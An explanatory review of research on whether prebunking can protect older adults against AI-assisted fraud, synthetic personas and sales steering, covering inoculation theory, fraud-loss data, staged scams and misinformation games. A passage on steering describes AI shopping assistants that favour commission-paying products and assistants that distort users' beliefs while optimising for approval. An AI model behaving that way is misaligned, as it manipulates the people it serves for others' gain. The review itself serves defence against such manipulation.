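# Can inoculation protect older adults against AI-generated persuasion and sales tactics?

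## What inoculation is and what it would have to defend against

Psychological inoculation is a way of building resistance to persuasion in advance. A person gets a warning that someone may try to influence them, then sees a weakened example of the attempt and its refutation. Psychologists devised the method in the early 1960s to protect beliefs against hostile arguments. Researchers and public bodies call it prebunking when they deliver it as a text, video or game before people see misleading content they are likely to encounter. Most prebunking so far has dealt with false news. Whether inoculation can also protect people against AI-generated persuasion, from fraudulent messages to ordinary sales talk, is a newer question with much less evidence.

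Studies of older adults set the minimum age anywhere from 50 to 65. Retired people who lose savings to fraud have little time or income to replace them. But judgement does not simply decline with age. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, reports that people over 65 see and share more false information on social media than younger adults do, yet are better at telling true headlines from false ones. Nobody has explained why both are true. Poor digital skills, more trust in news and reasons for sharing other than accuracy may explain the first finding, and greater knowledge the second. If so, a course that only teaches older people to spot false headlines may address the wrong weakness.

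### McGuire's theory

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, studied beliefs that nobody disputes. People avoid arguments against what they believe, so they grow very sure of such beliefs and never learn to defend them. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), McGuire compared the believer to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who needs a dose of weakened virus before being exposed to the full-strength one.

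The process begins with threat, which in this literature means a person's realisation that their position is open to attack. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, distinguishes threat, an effect on the person, from forewarning, a feature of the message. A forewarning tells readers that others will try to change their minds, perhaps with strong arguments. This is the usual way to produce threat, but an unfamiliar counterargument can also produce it without an explicit warning. Compton describes a threshold of concern that people must reach before they start defending their position. Threat beyond that point does not appear to increase resistance.

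The next step is a weakened attack, usually two or three arguments against the person's position. These arguments have to stimulate the person's defences "without overcoming" them, as McGuire wrote in a companion paper. A refutation follows immediately, which reduces the force of those particular arguments and shows the reader how to answer an argument. McGuire expected people to then think up further objections and replies on their own, so that they would be practised by the time they faced a full-strength attack some days later.

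He tested this on 168 students, using four health beliefs that nearly all of them held, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal. On a 15-point scale, average belief was 12.44 among students who read nothing and 9.94 among those who read only a 600-word attack. Students who first read a refutation of the attack's arguments averaged 12.16. Reading only arguments in favour of the belief before the attack helped little (10.54). When the attack used arguments that the refutation had not covered, the average was 9.96, about the same as with no defence. Students who had read both a refutation and supporting arguments averaged about 11.25 after an attack with new arguments.

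Two earlier experiments had found protection against new arguments. They left two days or a week between defence and attack, whereas this one left no gap. McGuire thought this explained the difference, because people need time to build a case for something they have never had to defend. He predicted that this wider protection would grow for a while and then fade as the motivation wore off. Researchers now use the word transfer for protection against material, tactics or channels that the training did not include. Henderson and Pallett, in *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, cite later work in which resistance carried over to other arguments on the same topic, and sometimes to related topics. Fraudsters can change their scripts quickly, so a defence without transfer would be of little use against them.

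The students in McGuire's experiments read an authoritative-sounding message because an experimenter made them. He thought it risky to generalise from this to attacks by friends, peers or an authority figure in the room, which are roles that fraudsters often play.

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, which McGuire had run with Demetrios Papageorgis, on 679 students in the Netherlands and again found the basic effect. An attack two to seven days after the treatment lowered belief by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among untreated ones and 2.40 among those who had read supporting arguments. The advantage over no treatment was clear for a belief about investing in education but not for one about antibiotics. The experiment is decent evidence about how young people (the average age was 20) defend things they already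 believe, but only indirect evidence about how a 75-year-old decides whether to trust a caller.

### Varieties of inoculation, and its neighbours

McGuire's messages were claim-based (often called "issue-based"), meaning that they refuted particular arguments on a particular topic. A claim-based message about fraud might warn that a caller will say your account is compromised and ask you to move the money to a "safe" one, and explain that banks do not do this. Technique-based inoculation instead teaches a tactic, such as false urgency, in the hope that people will recognise it in a call about a bank account, a parcel or a grandchild in trouble.

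The technique-based form applies to far more messages for the same effort, and many of the recent misinformation games use it. Fransen and colleagues object that it is a different process under the same name. McGuire's treatment gets people to strengthen a belief they already hold, while training in techniques gets them to spot manipulation, which may still sway them. The objection has less force for scams than for vaccines or climate change, because a scam's target often has no prior belief to strengthen and the training has to prevent a payment. But people can still recognise a trick and fall for it, and trials that measure only recognition don't test whether they do.

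Inoculation can also be passive or active. In the passive form, people read or watch a ready-made refutation. In the active form, they produce their own or play a game such as *Bad News*, in which they act as someone spreading misinformation. Many researchers expect active training to work better because it demands more thought, but Henderson and Pallett note evidence on both sides. A booster is a later reminder or repeat of either form, meant to slow forgetting.

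Several neighbouring methods leave out part of the sequence:

- A forewarning on its own gives notice that a persuasion attempt may be coming, with no refutation and no practice. It can misfire. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite an experiment in which a general warning about misleading content lowered people's belief in true headlines along with false ones.
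- Debunking corrects a falsehood after people have met it. It works, but usually some of the original influence survives the correction.
- An accuracy prompt reminds people to consider whether something is true, for example just before they share it. It teaches nothing about manipulation, and nobody has to sign up for it.
- Literacy courses teach people to find and evaluate information, or to use digital tools, over anything from a few minutes to several weeks. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* locates the difference in threat: inoculation has to make people feel vulnerable enough to start defending themselves, and a course need not.

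In practice, inoculation overlaps with other interventions. A bank leaflet that shows a typical scam text and explains what is wrong with it comes close to inoculation, even if the bank calls it something else.

### Three threats

AI-assisted fraud is the most familiar of the threats. A criminal uses AI to write, translate, personalise or voice an attempt to get money or information by deception. As in older frauds, the criminal at some point makes a false claim, such as that an account has been compromised or that a non-existent investment is real, and a person who knows what to look for could spot it.

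A synthetic persona is an invented or impersonated person with an AI-generated face, voice or conversation. The deception is about who is speaking, so everything a fake friend writes about gardening over three months may be accurate. Personas often serve fraud, but a company or political campaign could use one too. Training people to check claims would not address this deception unless it also taught them to check identities, for instance by calling back on a known number.

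The third threat is lawful selling by systems that companies build to persuade or to hold attention, through steering and engagement optimisation. Steering means that an AI assistant moves a user towards a product or choice that serves someone else. Engagement optimisation means designing or training a system to maximise time, replies or purchases, whether or not the user benefits. Suppose a woman of 70 asks a shopping assistant about hearing aids. It recommends one whose maker pays a commission, describes the battery life and warranty correctly, and leaves out a cheaper model that would suit her equally well. A fact-check would find no errors in its answer. Van der Linden and colleagues give a similar example from the news, in which a widely shared headline said that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline was accurate, but it implied that the vaccine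 had caused the death, and there was no evidence for that at the time.

Steering also makes the first step of inoculation harder. People can easily see a stranger asking for gift cards as an attacker, but an assistant that has been useful for months is more like one of McGuire's undisputed beliefs, because its user has never had reason to question it. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) proposes a course that would inoculate people against the influence of AI assistants by letting them experience the assistants' failures, but acknowledges that nobody has tested the idea. It describes the distortion as a by-product of optimising for user approval, with no adversary involved. The proposal builds on an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude, in which users gave higher ratings to the exchanges with more potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions.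 People may not want protection from something they are enjoying. When there is little manipulation to recognise, or users don't much want to recognise it, the alternative is a structural safeguard that works without their noticing any manipulation, such as a payment delay or a limit on what a model may do.

### Telling suspicion from discernment

People who catch more scams after a course may have learned to tell scams from honest messages, or they may just trust all messages less. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure these two effects separately.

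In a typical test people sort a mixture of scams and honest messages. A scam that they call a scam is a hit, and an honest message that they call a scam is a false alarm. The theory assumes that each message arouses some amount of suspicion and that people say "scam" when it passes a cut-off, the criterion. Suspicion varies within both kinds of message, along two bell curves of equal width, with the curve for scams centred higher if the person can tell them apart at all. Two measures follow:

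d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance on the bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Here z(hit rate) is the distance from the criterion up to the centre of the scam curve, and z(false alarm rate) is the distance from the criterion up to the centre of the honest curve, which is negative if that centre lies below the criterion. The measure of discernment, d′, is the first distance minus the second. The subtraction cancels the criterion and leaves the distance between the two centres, which is 0 for someone who cannot tell the difference between scam and honest. The measure of response bias, c, is the average of the two distances with the sign reversed. It shows how far the criterion sits from the midpoint between the curves, and a negative c means a leaning towards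 "scam".

The last row of this table uses the worked example from *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), and the other two rows are invented for comparison.

| | Scams called scams | Honest messages called scams | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Afterwards, more suspicious of everything | 93% | 69% | 1.0 | −1.0 |
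| Afterwards, better at telling them apart | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Both kinds of training raise the share of scams caught to 93%, so a test made up only of scams could not distinguish one kind of training from the other. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke make this criticism of studies that measure only how well people spot misinformation, in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. Someone who labels 99% of scams and 99% of honest messages as scams catches nearly every scam but has a d′ of zero, meaning no ability to tell the two apart.

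The number of honest messages rejected for each extra scam caught depends on how rare scams are. If 50 messages in 1,000 are scams, the person in the middle row catches about 12 more of them after training than before, but also rejects about 364 more of the 950 honest messages. Some of those will be from a hospital or the bank's real fraud department.

Greater suspicion can still be useful. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, studied phishing, the use of deceptive emails to obtain passwords or money, and concluded that interventions aimed at response bias had a greater net benefit than those aimed at sensitivity, their term for d′. This is plausible where missing a scam does great harm and wrongly rejecting an email leads only to a phone call, but less so for news, where general distrust is itself a harm. Researchers also disagree about which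 of the two changes inoculation produces. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five studies of two games and found that the games only increased distrust, while Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, found that inoculation improved discrimination across 33 experiments.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham count a true story called true as a hit, rather than a false story called false, which leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c. Both measures also require a correct answer for each item. The experimenter knows which messages are scams, but in steering each statement may be true, so somebody first has to decide what counts as a bad recommendation. For steering, it may be more sensible to measure what people end up buying.

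### What each kind of evidence can show

Most of the evidence comes from online experiments. Researchers randomly assign people to training or a control group, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the training. They can also mix honest and deceptive items and calculate d′ and c. But the participants know they are judging messages, and they have no money at stake. Hakim et al. (2020) note that it is difficult to phish people in a laboratory. Canfield, Davis and colleagues addressed this problem in *Replication* by comparing scores on a phishing test with logs from people's own computers.

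A field trial delivers the training in everyday life and sometimes measures the outcome there too. In a field study on YouTube, short videos improved viewers' recognition of manipulation techniques, but van der Linden and colleagues knew of few other such studies and none that measured behaviour such as sharing.

In a staged scam, researchers send a harmless imitation to people who are not expecting it and record who responds. This comes closest to measuring how people respond to real scams. But unless researchers also send comparable honest messages, they learn how often people resist scams but not how often they reject honest messages, so general distrust will look like success.

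Surveys reach many more people and can show which groups report losses. They miss victims who never noticed the fraud or are ashamed to mention it. If trained people report fewer losses, that may only be because careful people sign up for training. A case report, such as a police account of a call in a cloned voice, shows that an attack is possible and how it unfolded. It doesn't show how common such calls are or whether a trained person would have hung up.

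## How vulnerable older adults are: loss figures, surveys and staged scams

Older Americans report losing more money to fraud than any younger age group, but the losses alone don't prove that they are easier to fool. Losses also depend on how often criminals approach people, how much money those people have, and whether they report the crime. Experiments come closer to measuring gullibility, and their results are mixed. Older people judge news headlines better than younger people do, but in a staged phone scam, about half of the very old people who answered went along with the caller.

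### What reported losses can't show

People aged 60 and over filed 201,266 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and lost $7.748 billion, 59% more than in 2024, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Of these complainants, 12,444 lost more than $100,000 each. The last column of this table shows each group's average loss per complaint.

| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
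|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $2.96 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 |

The loss per complaint climbs steadily from the twenties onwards, with no jump at 60. People in their fifties lose about six times as much per complaint as people in their twenties, and wealth is a more likely explanation than failing judgement. Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*, notes that Americans aged roughly 62 to 80 hold about 51% of the country's wealth, and millennials 11%. The oldest group's total loss is also large because the group spans more than three decades of age, while the others span one each. That total includes $568 million from business email compromise, in which criminals trick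 someone into wiring money to a false supplier or colleague, and some of those complainants were reporting their company's loss.

A group's reported losses are roughly the number of attempts on its members multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed, the average amount taken each time, and the share of losses that victims report. Only the share of attempts that succeed reflects how easy the members are to fool. If criminals approach two groups equally often and succeed equally often, but one group has five times the savings, its losses could be five times as large. Complaints are also a poor guide to the number of attempts, since most people who ignore a scam text tell nobody. Criminals have a reason to target people with savings, and a story about Medicare or a pension selects for older people even without deliberate targeting.

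Under-reporting is an even bigger problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, keeps its own complaint database, in which people over 60 reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, according to Inland News Today's *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (2026). That is less than half of the FBI's figure for the same year. The FTC estimates that the true losses were between about $13 billion and $119.5 billion.

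That range is wide because its high and low estimates rest on different assumptions about how much fraud goes unreported. For the high estimate in its report on the previous year, the FTC (2025) assumed that complaints capture 2% of losses below $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. These rates come from nine enforcement cases in which researchers could check which known victims had complained. None of the nine had an average loss of $10,000 or more, though losses of that size make up 93% of the money in the database. For its low estimate, the FTC assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had reported it. That assumption reduced the 2024 estimate for older adults from $81.5 billion to $10.1 billion.

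According to the same FTC report, people over 60 were less likely than those aged 18 to 59, relative to their numbers in the population, to report losing any money to fraud in 2024. This fits poorly with the common belief that older adults are more vulnerable. They were much more likely to report a fraud they had spotted and avoided, and about 74% of their reports involved no loss. They may be better at spotting fraud or just more willing to report it, and the FTC doesn't claim to know which.

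Age differences also vary by type of scam. Older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report a loss to fake technical support and nearly three times as likely to report one to a false prize or lottery. The difference was less than 40% for romance scams and government impersonation. Older adults were less likely than younger people to report losing money to online shopping fraud, fake jobs or investment scams, but investment scams still cost them the most. In the FBI's data for 2025, people over 60 filed 16,926 complaints about investment scams and reported losing $3.5 billion, or about $208,000 per complaint.

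AI's share of these losses is unclear. The FBI began counting complaints that mention AI in 2025, and people over 60 filed 3,143 of them, with losses of $352 million, less than 5% of the group's total. But the count depends on victims knowing or suspecting that AI played a part. They can't tell from a well-written message whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and the FBI thinks many do not realise that AI was involved.

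### Older people are better judges of headlines

Experiments can remove the effects of wealth, targeting and reporting from age comparisons by giving everyone the same material. Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true or false. With 256,337 judgements, they could estimate discernment (how well people told true headlines from false ones) separately from response bias (a general tendency to answer "true" or "false").

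Older participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones. The coefficient for age was 0.38 (95% credible interval 0.29 to 0.47), on a scale where average discernment was 1.19. Analytical thinking had a larger coefficient, 0.66, and formal education had no credible effect. Older participants were also more inclined to call any headline false, with a coefficient of −0.19. Together, better discernment and this inclination made them especially good at catching false headlines. If older people were simply more gullible, they would have been worse at discernment and more inclined to call headlines true.

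This is strong evidence about headlines but weaker evidence about fraud. Participants judged headlines more accurately when they saw the source, and they were much more likely to believe headlines they recognised. Relying on sources and familiarity is sensible with news, but a criminal who claims to be calling from Medicare or Amazon exploits both habits, since the name is familiar and the source appears official. The experiments also involved no conversation, time pressure or money. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Educated but easily fooled*, they took place between 2006 and 2023, so most predate the wide use of chatbots.

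The participants are another reason for caution. Their average age was 41 and the oldest was 88, so the very old had little influence on the result. Sultan and colleagues warn that older people who take part in online studies probably have better digital skills than others their age. Recruitment also mattered in their own data, where participants recruited through the online platform MTurk outperformed those recruited through Lucid, another platform, by 0.60, which is more than the coefficient for age.

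The advantage may not hold everywhere either. In *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world*, a 2020 survey, older people believed less misinformation than younger people in Ireland, Spain, the UK and the US, but slightly more in Mexico. If ageing itself improved people's judgement, the direction should be the same in all five countries. Older people's reading and experiences in each country may matter more than their age.

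### A staged call to people in their eighties

Surveys suggest that about 1 in 18 older Americans without cognitive impairment falls victim to financial fraud each year. That figure relies on victims noticing the fraud and admitting to it. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by staging a scam. They invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force, and contacted 644 people, with an average age of 85.6, from a long-running Chicago-area study of ageing.

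In late 2021 the researchers sent each person two letters about suspicious activity on a file that affected their Social Security and Medicare benefits. A live agent then called them up to two times, repeated the story and asked for personal information. Participants could also call a number in the letter. They had agreed to the wider study but did not know about this part.

The researchers sorted people by how they responded to the calls. They classed people as "sceptical" if they gave no personal information and either refused to cooperate, questioned the caller or asked what the agency was.

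| | No contact by phone | Spoke, sceptical | Spoke, not sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 441 (68.5%) | 97 (15.1%) | 106 (16.4%) |
| Average age | 85.5 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Had dementia | 14.3% | 4.1% | 14.2% |
| Financial literacy (% correct) | 74.7 | 80.0 | 72.8 |
| Lack of scam awareness (1 to 7) | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.55 |
| Loneliness | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Trust | 24.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 |

The figure of 16.4% may understate how vulnerable older adults are. The 68.5% who did not engage neither picked up the phone nor called the number, so it is unclear whether they would have recognised the scam. Some may have been out, and others may never answer unknown callers. Of the 203 people who spoke to the agent, 106 (52%) went along with the story. Of the 17 who rang the number themselves, 12 went along with it. Not answering the phone may have protected more people in this experiment than recognising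 the scam did.

The "not sceptical" category is loose, because a person could enter it just by confirming that they had not changed their account, which many people would tell a real official. Nearly three-quarters of this group, or about 12% of all participants, gave away personal information, and close to 5% of all participants gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. Yu and colleagues think a real scam would deceive more people, because criminals use the names of real agencies.

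The experiment can't show that older people are easier to fool than younger ones, because it didn't test younger people. It also included no honest calls, so it can't distinguish people who spotted the scam from people who distrust callers in general. The participants were unusual too. They had 16 years of education on average, 92% were White, and 78% were women. Most lived in retirement communities or subsidised housing for older people.

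Email was less effective. Only 223 participants had a valid address on file, and 8 of them clicked the link. In 2025 Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and about 11% clicked. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 6% to 18%. Reuters and Heiding had picked nine emails that seemed especially persuasive, as a criminal might, which could have raised the rate. But the volunteers knew they would receive emails for a behavioural study. They came from a large retirement community and a computer club for older people, so many were probably comfortable online. The test included no human-written emails or younger recipients, so it can't show whether AI made the emails more effective or age made the readers more vulnerable. People who click a link would also have to take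 several more steps before losing money.

### Possible causes

The Chicago experiment suggests that dementia makes people much less able to resist once a conversation starts, though the numbers are small. Of the 82 participants with dementia, 19 had contact with the caller, and 15 of those 19 went along with the story (79%), compared with 91 of the 184 people without dementia who had contact (49%). But dementia explains little overall, since 91 of the 106 people who went along did not have it. When Yu and colleagues left out everyone with dementia, the differences in cognition and financial literacy were no longer statistically significant. Milder decline may still matter, but this experiment gives only weak evidence for it.

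The three groups did not differ in loneliness or in the size of their social networks. But the staged scam was a short phone call about a benefits file, which gives a lonely person little reason to stay on the line. The result may not apply to romance and investment scams, in which the criminal can offer company or friendship for weeks or months. In the FBI's data, people over 60 reported losing $584 million to romance and similar scams, or about $57,000 per complaint. Loneliness probably played a part in those losses, but complaint data don't record how lonely the victims were, a staged call can't test it, and no ethics board would let researchers stage a fake romance.

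In Chicago, people who went along with the caller scored about the same on general trust as those who didn't, and older participants in the headline experiments were more suspicious than younger ones. These results don't support the common view that older people are too trusting. Trust in particular institutions may matter more, because a person can be wary of strangers in general and still obey someone who seems to be a government official. The FTC phones some older people who have lost money to criminals impersonating its staff. Many say they complied because they believed they were dealing with a federal agency, and that threats of legal action made them act before they could consult anyone. These are victims' explanations after the event, with no comparison group, but they are consistent with a scam that relies on authority and urgency.

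Lack of digital experience would explain why older people lose money to fake technical support so much more often than younger people. Someone who can't tell a real security warning from a pop-up advertisement must rely mostly on what the "technician" tells them. Unfamiliar ways of paying may add to the problem. People over 60 lost $257 million of the $389 million lost through cryptocurrency kiosks, machines that turn cash into digital currency. But less time online also means less exposure to some frauds, which may be why older people report fewer losses to online shopping scams. Neither the headline analysis nor the Chicago experiment measured digital skill, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect.

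The clearest predictor in Chicago was scam awareness, which the researchers had measured with a questionnaire. People who went along with the caller had the lowest awareness, even after the researchers excluded people with dementia. This is encouraging because training might raise awareness. But the result is a correlation, and people who know more about scams may differ in other ways. The difference in awareness was also modest, at less than half a standard deviation, so many people with good awareness still went along, and a questionnaire would not reliably identify future victims.

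### Who carries the risk

Many older adults lose nothing to fraud and most victims lose a modest sum, but a few lose their savings, which pulls the average far above the typical loss. Among people over 60 who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, the median loss was $900 and the mean was about $22,000. According to Inland News Today, the 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more in 2025 accounted for 70% of the money lost.

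An average of people's judgement can hide a vulnerable minority in the same way. Suppose 90 of 100 older people would fall for a certain scam 1% of the time, and the other 10 would fall for it 20% of the time. The average is 2.9%, slightly lower than in a younger group where everyone has a 3% chance. Yet those 10 would account for more than two-thirds of the older victims. If they also rarely join online studies, researchers could truthfully report that older people have better judgement while the worst losses continue. Something like this may explain why the headline experiments and the loss figures seem to conflict.

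The evidence points to a few overlapping vulnerable groups. People over 80 had a median reported loss of $1,650, the highest of any age group, and their losses most often began with a phone call. Someone else filed about 16% of the reports on their behalf, and the median loss in those cases was $6,000. People with dementia seem to be at high risk once a caller gets through to them. Another group is people who know little about scams, most of whom have no dementia and may not think of themselves as vulnerable. People with substantial savings who fall for investment, romance or impersonation scams lose the largest sums, and the FBI's figures suggest that many of them are still in their fifties.

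These groups need different kinds of help. Training may suit people who know little about scams. Someone with dementia may not remember the training when a scammer calls, and would probably gain more from call blocking or a relative who can see unusual payments. A wealthy 62-year-old may already know that scams exist and still not realise that the investment adviser they have been messaging for two months is a scammer.

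## Experiments on prebunking misinformation

Most of the evidence on prebunking comes from experiments with false and misleading news. People usually get better at spotting manipulation techniques after a game, video or text about them, at least for a few minutes. Psychologists disagree about whether participants also get better at telling true news from false, or just trust all news less. Only a few experiments have measured how people behave afterwards.

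### Games, videos and texts

Players of the browser game *Bad News* choose which fake stories to post, aiming to gain followers. Two meters show their follower count and credibility, and they lose if their credibility falls to zero. They earn badges for using six tactics: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The fake posts serve as the weakened attack described in inoculation theory. A game takes about 15 minutes. *Go Viral!*, a similar five-minute game, deals only with COVID-19 and covers three tactics. According to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, people had played *Bad News* more than a million times by 2022.

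Watching a video takes less effort. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five 90-second animations they had made with Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Each covers one technique: emotionally manipulative language, incoherence, scapegoating, false dichotomies (presenting two options as the only ones) or ad hominem attacks (criticising the person instead of the argument). Each video opens with a warning, explains why the technique misleads, and gives a harmless example, such as a joke from the cartoon *Family Guy*. The researchers avoided political examples so that viewers would not feel the video was attacking their side.

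Text is the oldest format, and the one McGuire used. A typical modern version is a short article about a single rumour. Other texts describe several techniques and let people practise naming them.

After any of these, participants usually rate headlines or social media posts on a seven-point scale. They may rate how reliable or manipulative each one is, or how willing they would be to share it.

### Short videos in the laboratory and on YouTube

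Roozenbeek and colleagues tested each prebunking video on about 1,080 Americans, half of whom watched an unrelated video about freezer burn as a control. Everyone then rated ten invented posts, some manipulative and some neutral. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better viewers of each prebunking video distinguished the two kinds of post than the control group did.

| Video | Spotting the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
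|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherence | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ad hominem attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The three smallest values, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, were not statistically significant. For every video, the effect on viewers' trust in posts that used the technique was only about a third to a half as large as the effect on their ability to spot it. The emotional-language video had a somewhat larger effect when the researchers repeated that experiment a year later.

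They then ran two of the videos as YouTube ads, in what was for some years the best-known field test of prebunking. Nearly a million US users watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, and after a median of 18.4 hours, YouTube showed some of them one optional question, which asked them to choose from four options the technique used in a headline. One headline said that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video.

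Viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often. The standardised effect (*h* = 0.09) corresponds to fewer than five extra correct answers per 100 people, and was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. It was larger for false dichotomies (0.13) than for emotional language (0.05). But a view cost only about five cents, so the campaign paid little more than a dollar for each additional person who could name the technique the next day. Every headline in the test was manipulative, so the result doesn't show whether viewers got better at telling manipulative headlines from non-manipulative ones.

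A newer field test, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (2026), found a much larger effect. Researchers showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation as an advertisement to 375,597 Instagram users in the UK. In a quiz about one invented headline, viewers were 21 percentage points better than a control group at identifying the manipulation, and the researchers still found an effect after five months. But only 806 people took the quiz, and people who choose to answer a quiz on Instagram may pay more attention to its advertisements than most. The users were also aged 18 to 34, so the study provides little evidence about people in their seventies.

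### Discernment or suspicion

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 42,530 people. On average, inoculation lowered people's credibility ratings of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised their ratings of real information by 0.20. Discernment, measured as the difference between the two ratings, improved by 0.20, which would put the average inoculated person ahead of about 58% of people who were not inoculated.

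Belief in real information rose, which suggests that inoculation did not make people suspicious of everything. But the averages for misinformation and real information come from different, overlapping sets of 31 and 26 studies, and only 12 studies reported discernment. Results also varied greatly between studies, and leaving out a single study could shrink the effect on misinformation from 0.36 to 0.27. The increase in belief in real information was strongest for climate change, possibly because some climate prebunks tell people the facts as well as warning them about falsehoods, whereas a lesson in manipulation techniques gives people no such facts. The mean ages in the studies ranged from 18 to 48, and 35 of the 42 studies tested people immediately after the training.

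Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the individual ratings from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*. For each point on the seven-point scale, they calculated the share of true items and the share of fake items that a participant rated at or above it. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under the curve measures discernment. It equals the probability that the participant rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means perfect discernment. Unlike d′, the area does not depend on the assumption that the evidence for true and fake items follows two bell curves of equal width. The researchers also measured response bias on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher number means that the participant calls items false more readily.

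The table gives their results for the largest sample and for the four experiments that had their own control group. Where researchers tested people several times after the game, the figure is the average.

| Group | People | Discernment before | Discernment after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, survey inside the game | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 experiment | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
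| Its control group | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, first experiment | 58 | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Its control group | 60 | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 2021, second experiment | 54 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Its control group | 56 | 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 experiment | 151 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Its control group | 235 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

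In the four controlled experiments, discernment rose by only 0.01 to 0.03 more among players than in the control group, while bias rose by 0.11 to 0.23 more. The earlier researchers had mostly compared average ratings of fake items before and after the game, and one of their papers did not report the ratings of true items. Players rated fake news as less reliable after the game, but mainly because they rated all news as less reliable. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham consider this potentially harmful. They think someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may come to more harm than someone who believes a false story about 5G masts.

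Their title says the games "do not improve" discrimination, which slightly overstates their results. Discernment did not fall in any group of players, and in the largest sample it rose from 0.88 to 0.91, a change far too consistent to be chance, though they call the effect almost negligible. That sample had no control group, and players rated the same five items, only two of them true, before and after the game.

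Simchon and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, also using signal detection theory. They fitted a single model to 33 experiments with 37,025 people, including tests of videos as well as games. Inoculated participants were better at telling reliable from unreliable news and showed no increase in response bias in either direction. Their curve lies above that of the control groups along its whole length, so the advantage does not depend on how suspicious a person is to begin with.

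Sample size can explain part of the disagreement. An improvement of 0.02 is almost impossible to detect with 58 or 96 players but would be clear with 37,025 people, so both sides could be measuring the same small gain, which the critics had too little data to confirm. But sample size can't explain the disagreement about bias, because Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found a clear rise in suspicion even in the small experiments.

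The choice of headlines may matter more there. In one experiment in the critics' reanalysis, players' bias rose from 0.21 to 0.36 after *Bad News* with one set of headlines, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 with another. Any average therefore depends on which headlines the experimenters chose. The format may matter as well, since the critics looked only at games.

The psychologist Tom Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that all 33 experiments came from the same extended group of researchers. If the group tends to write fake headlines with obvious signs of manipulation, participants could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news, and more experiments of the same kind would not fix the problem. He notes that Hoes and colleagues, who collected their own data, found in 2024 that participants became more sceptical but no better at telling true news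 from false. Stafford still thinks the new analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works.

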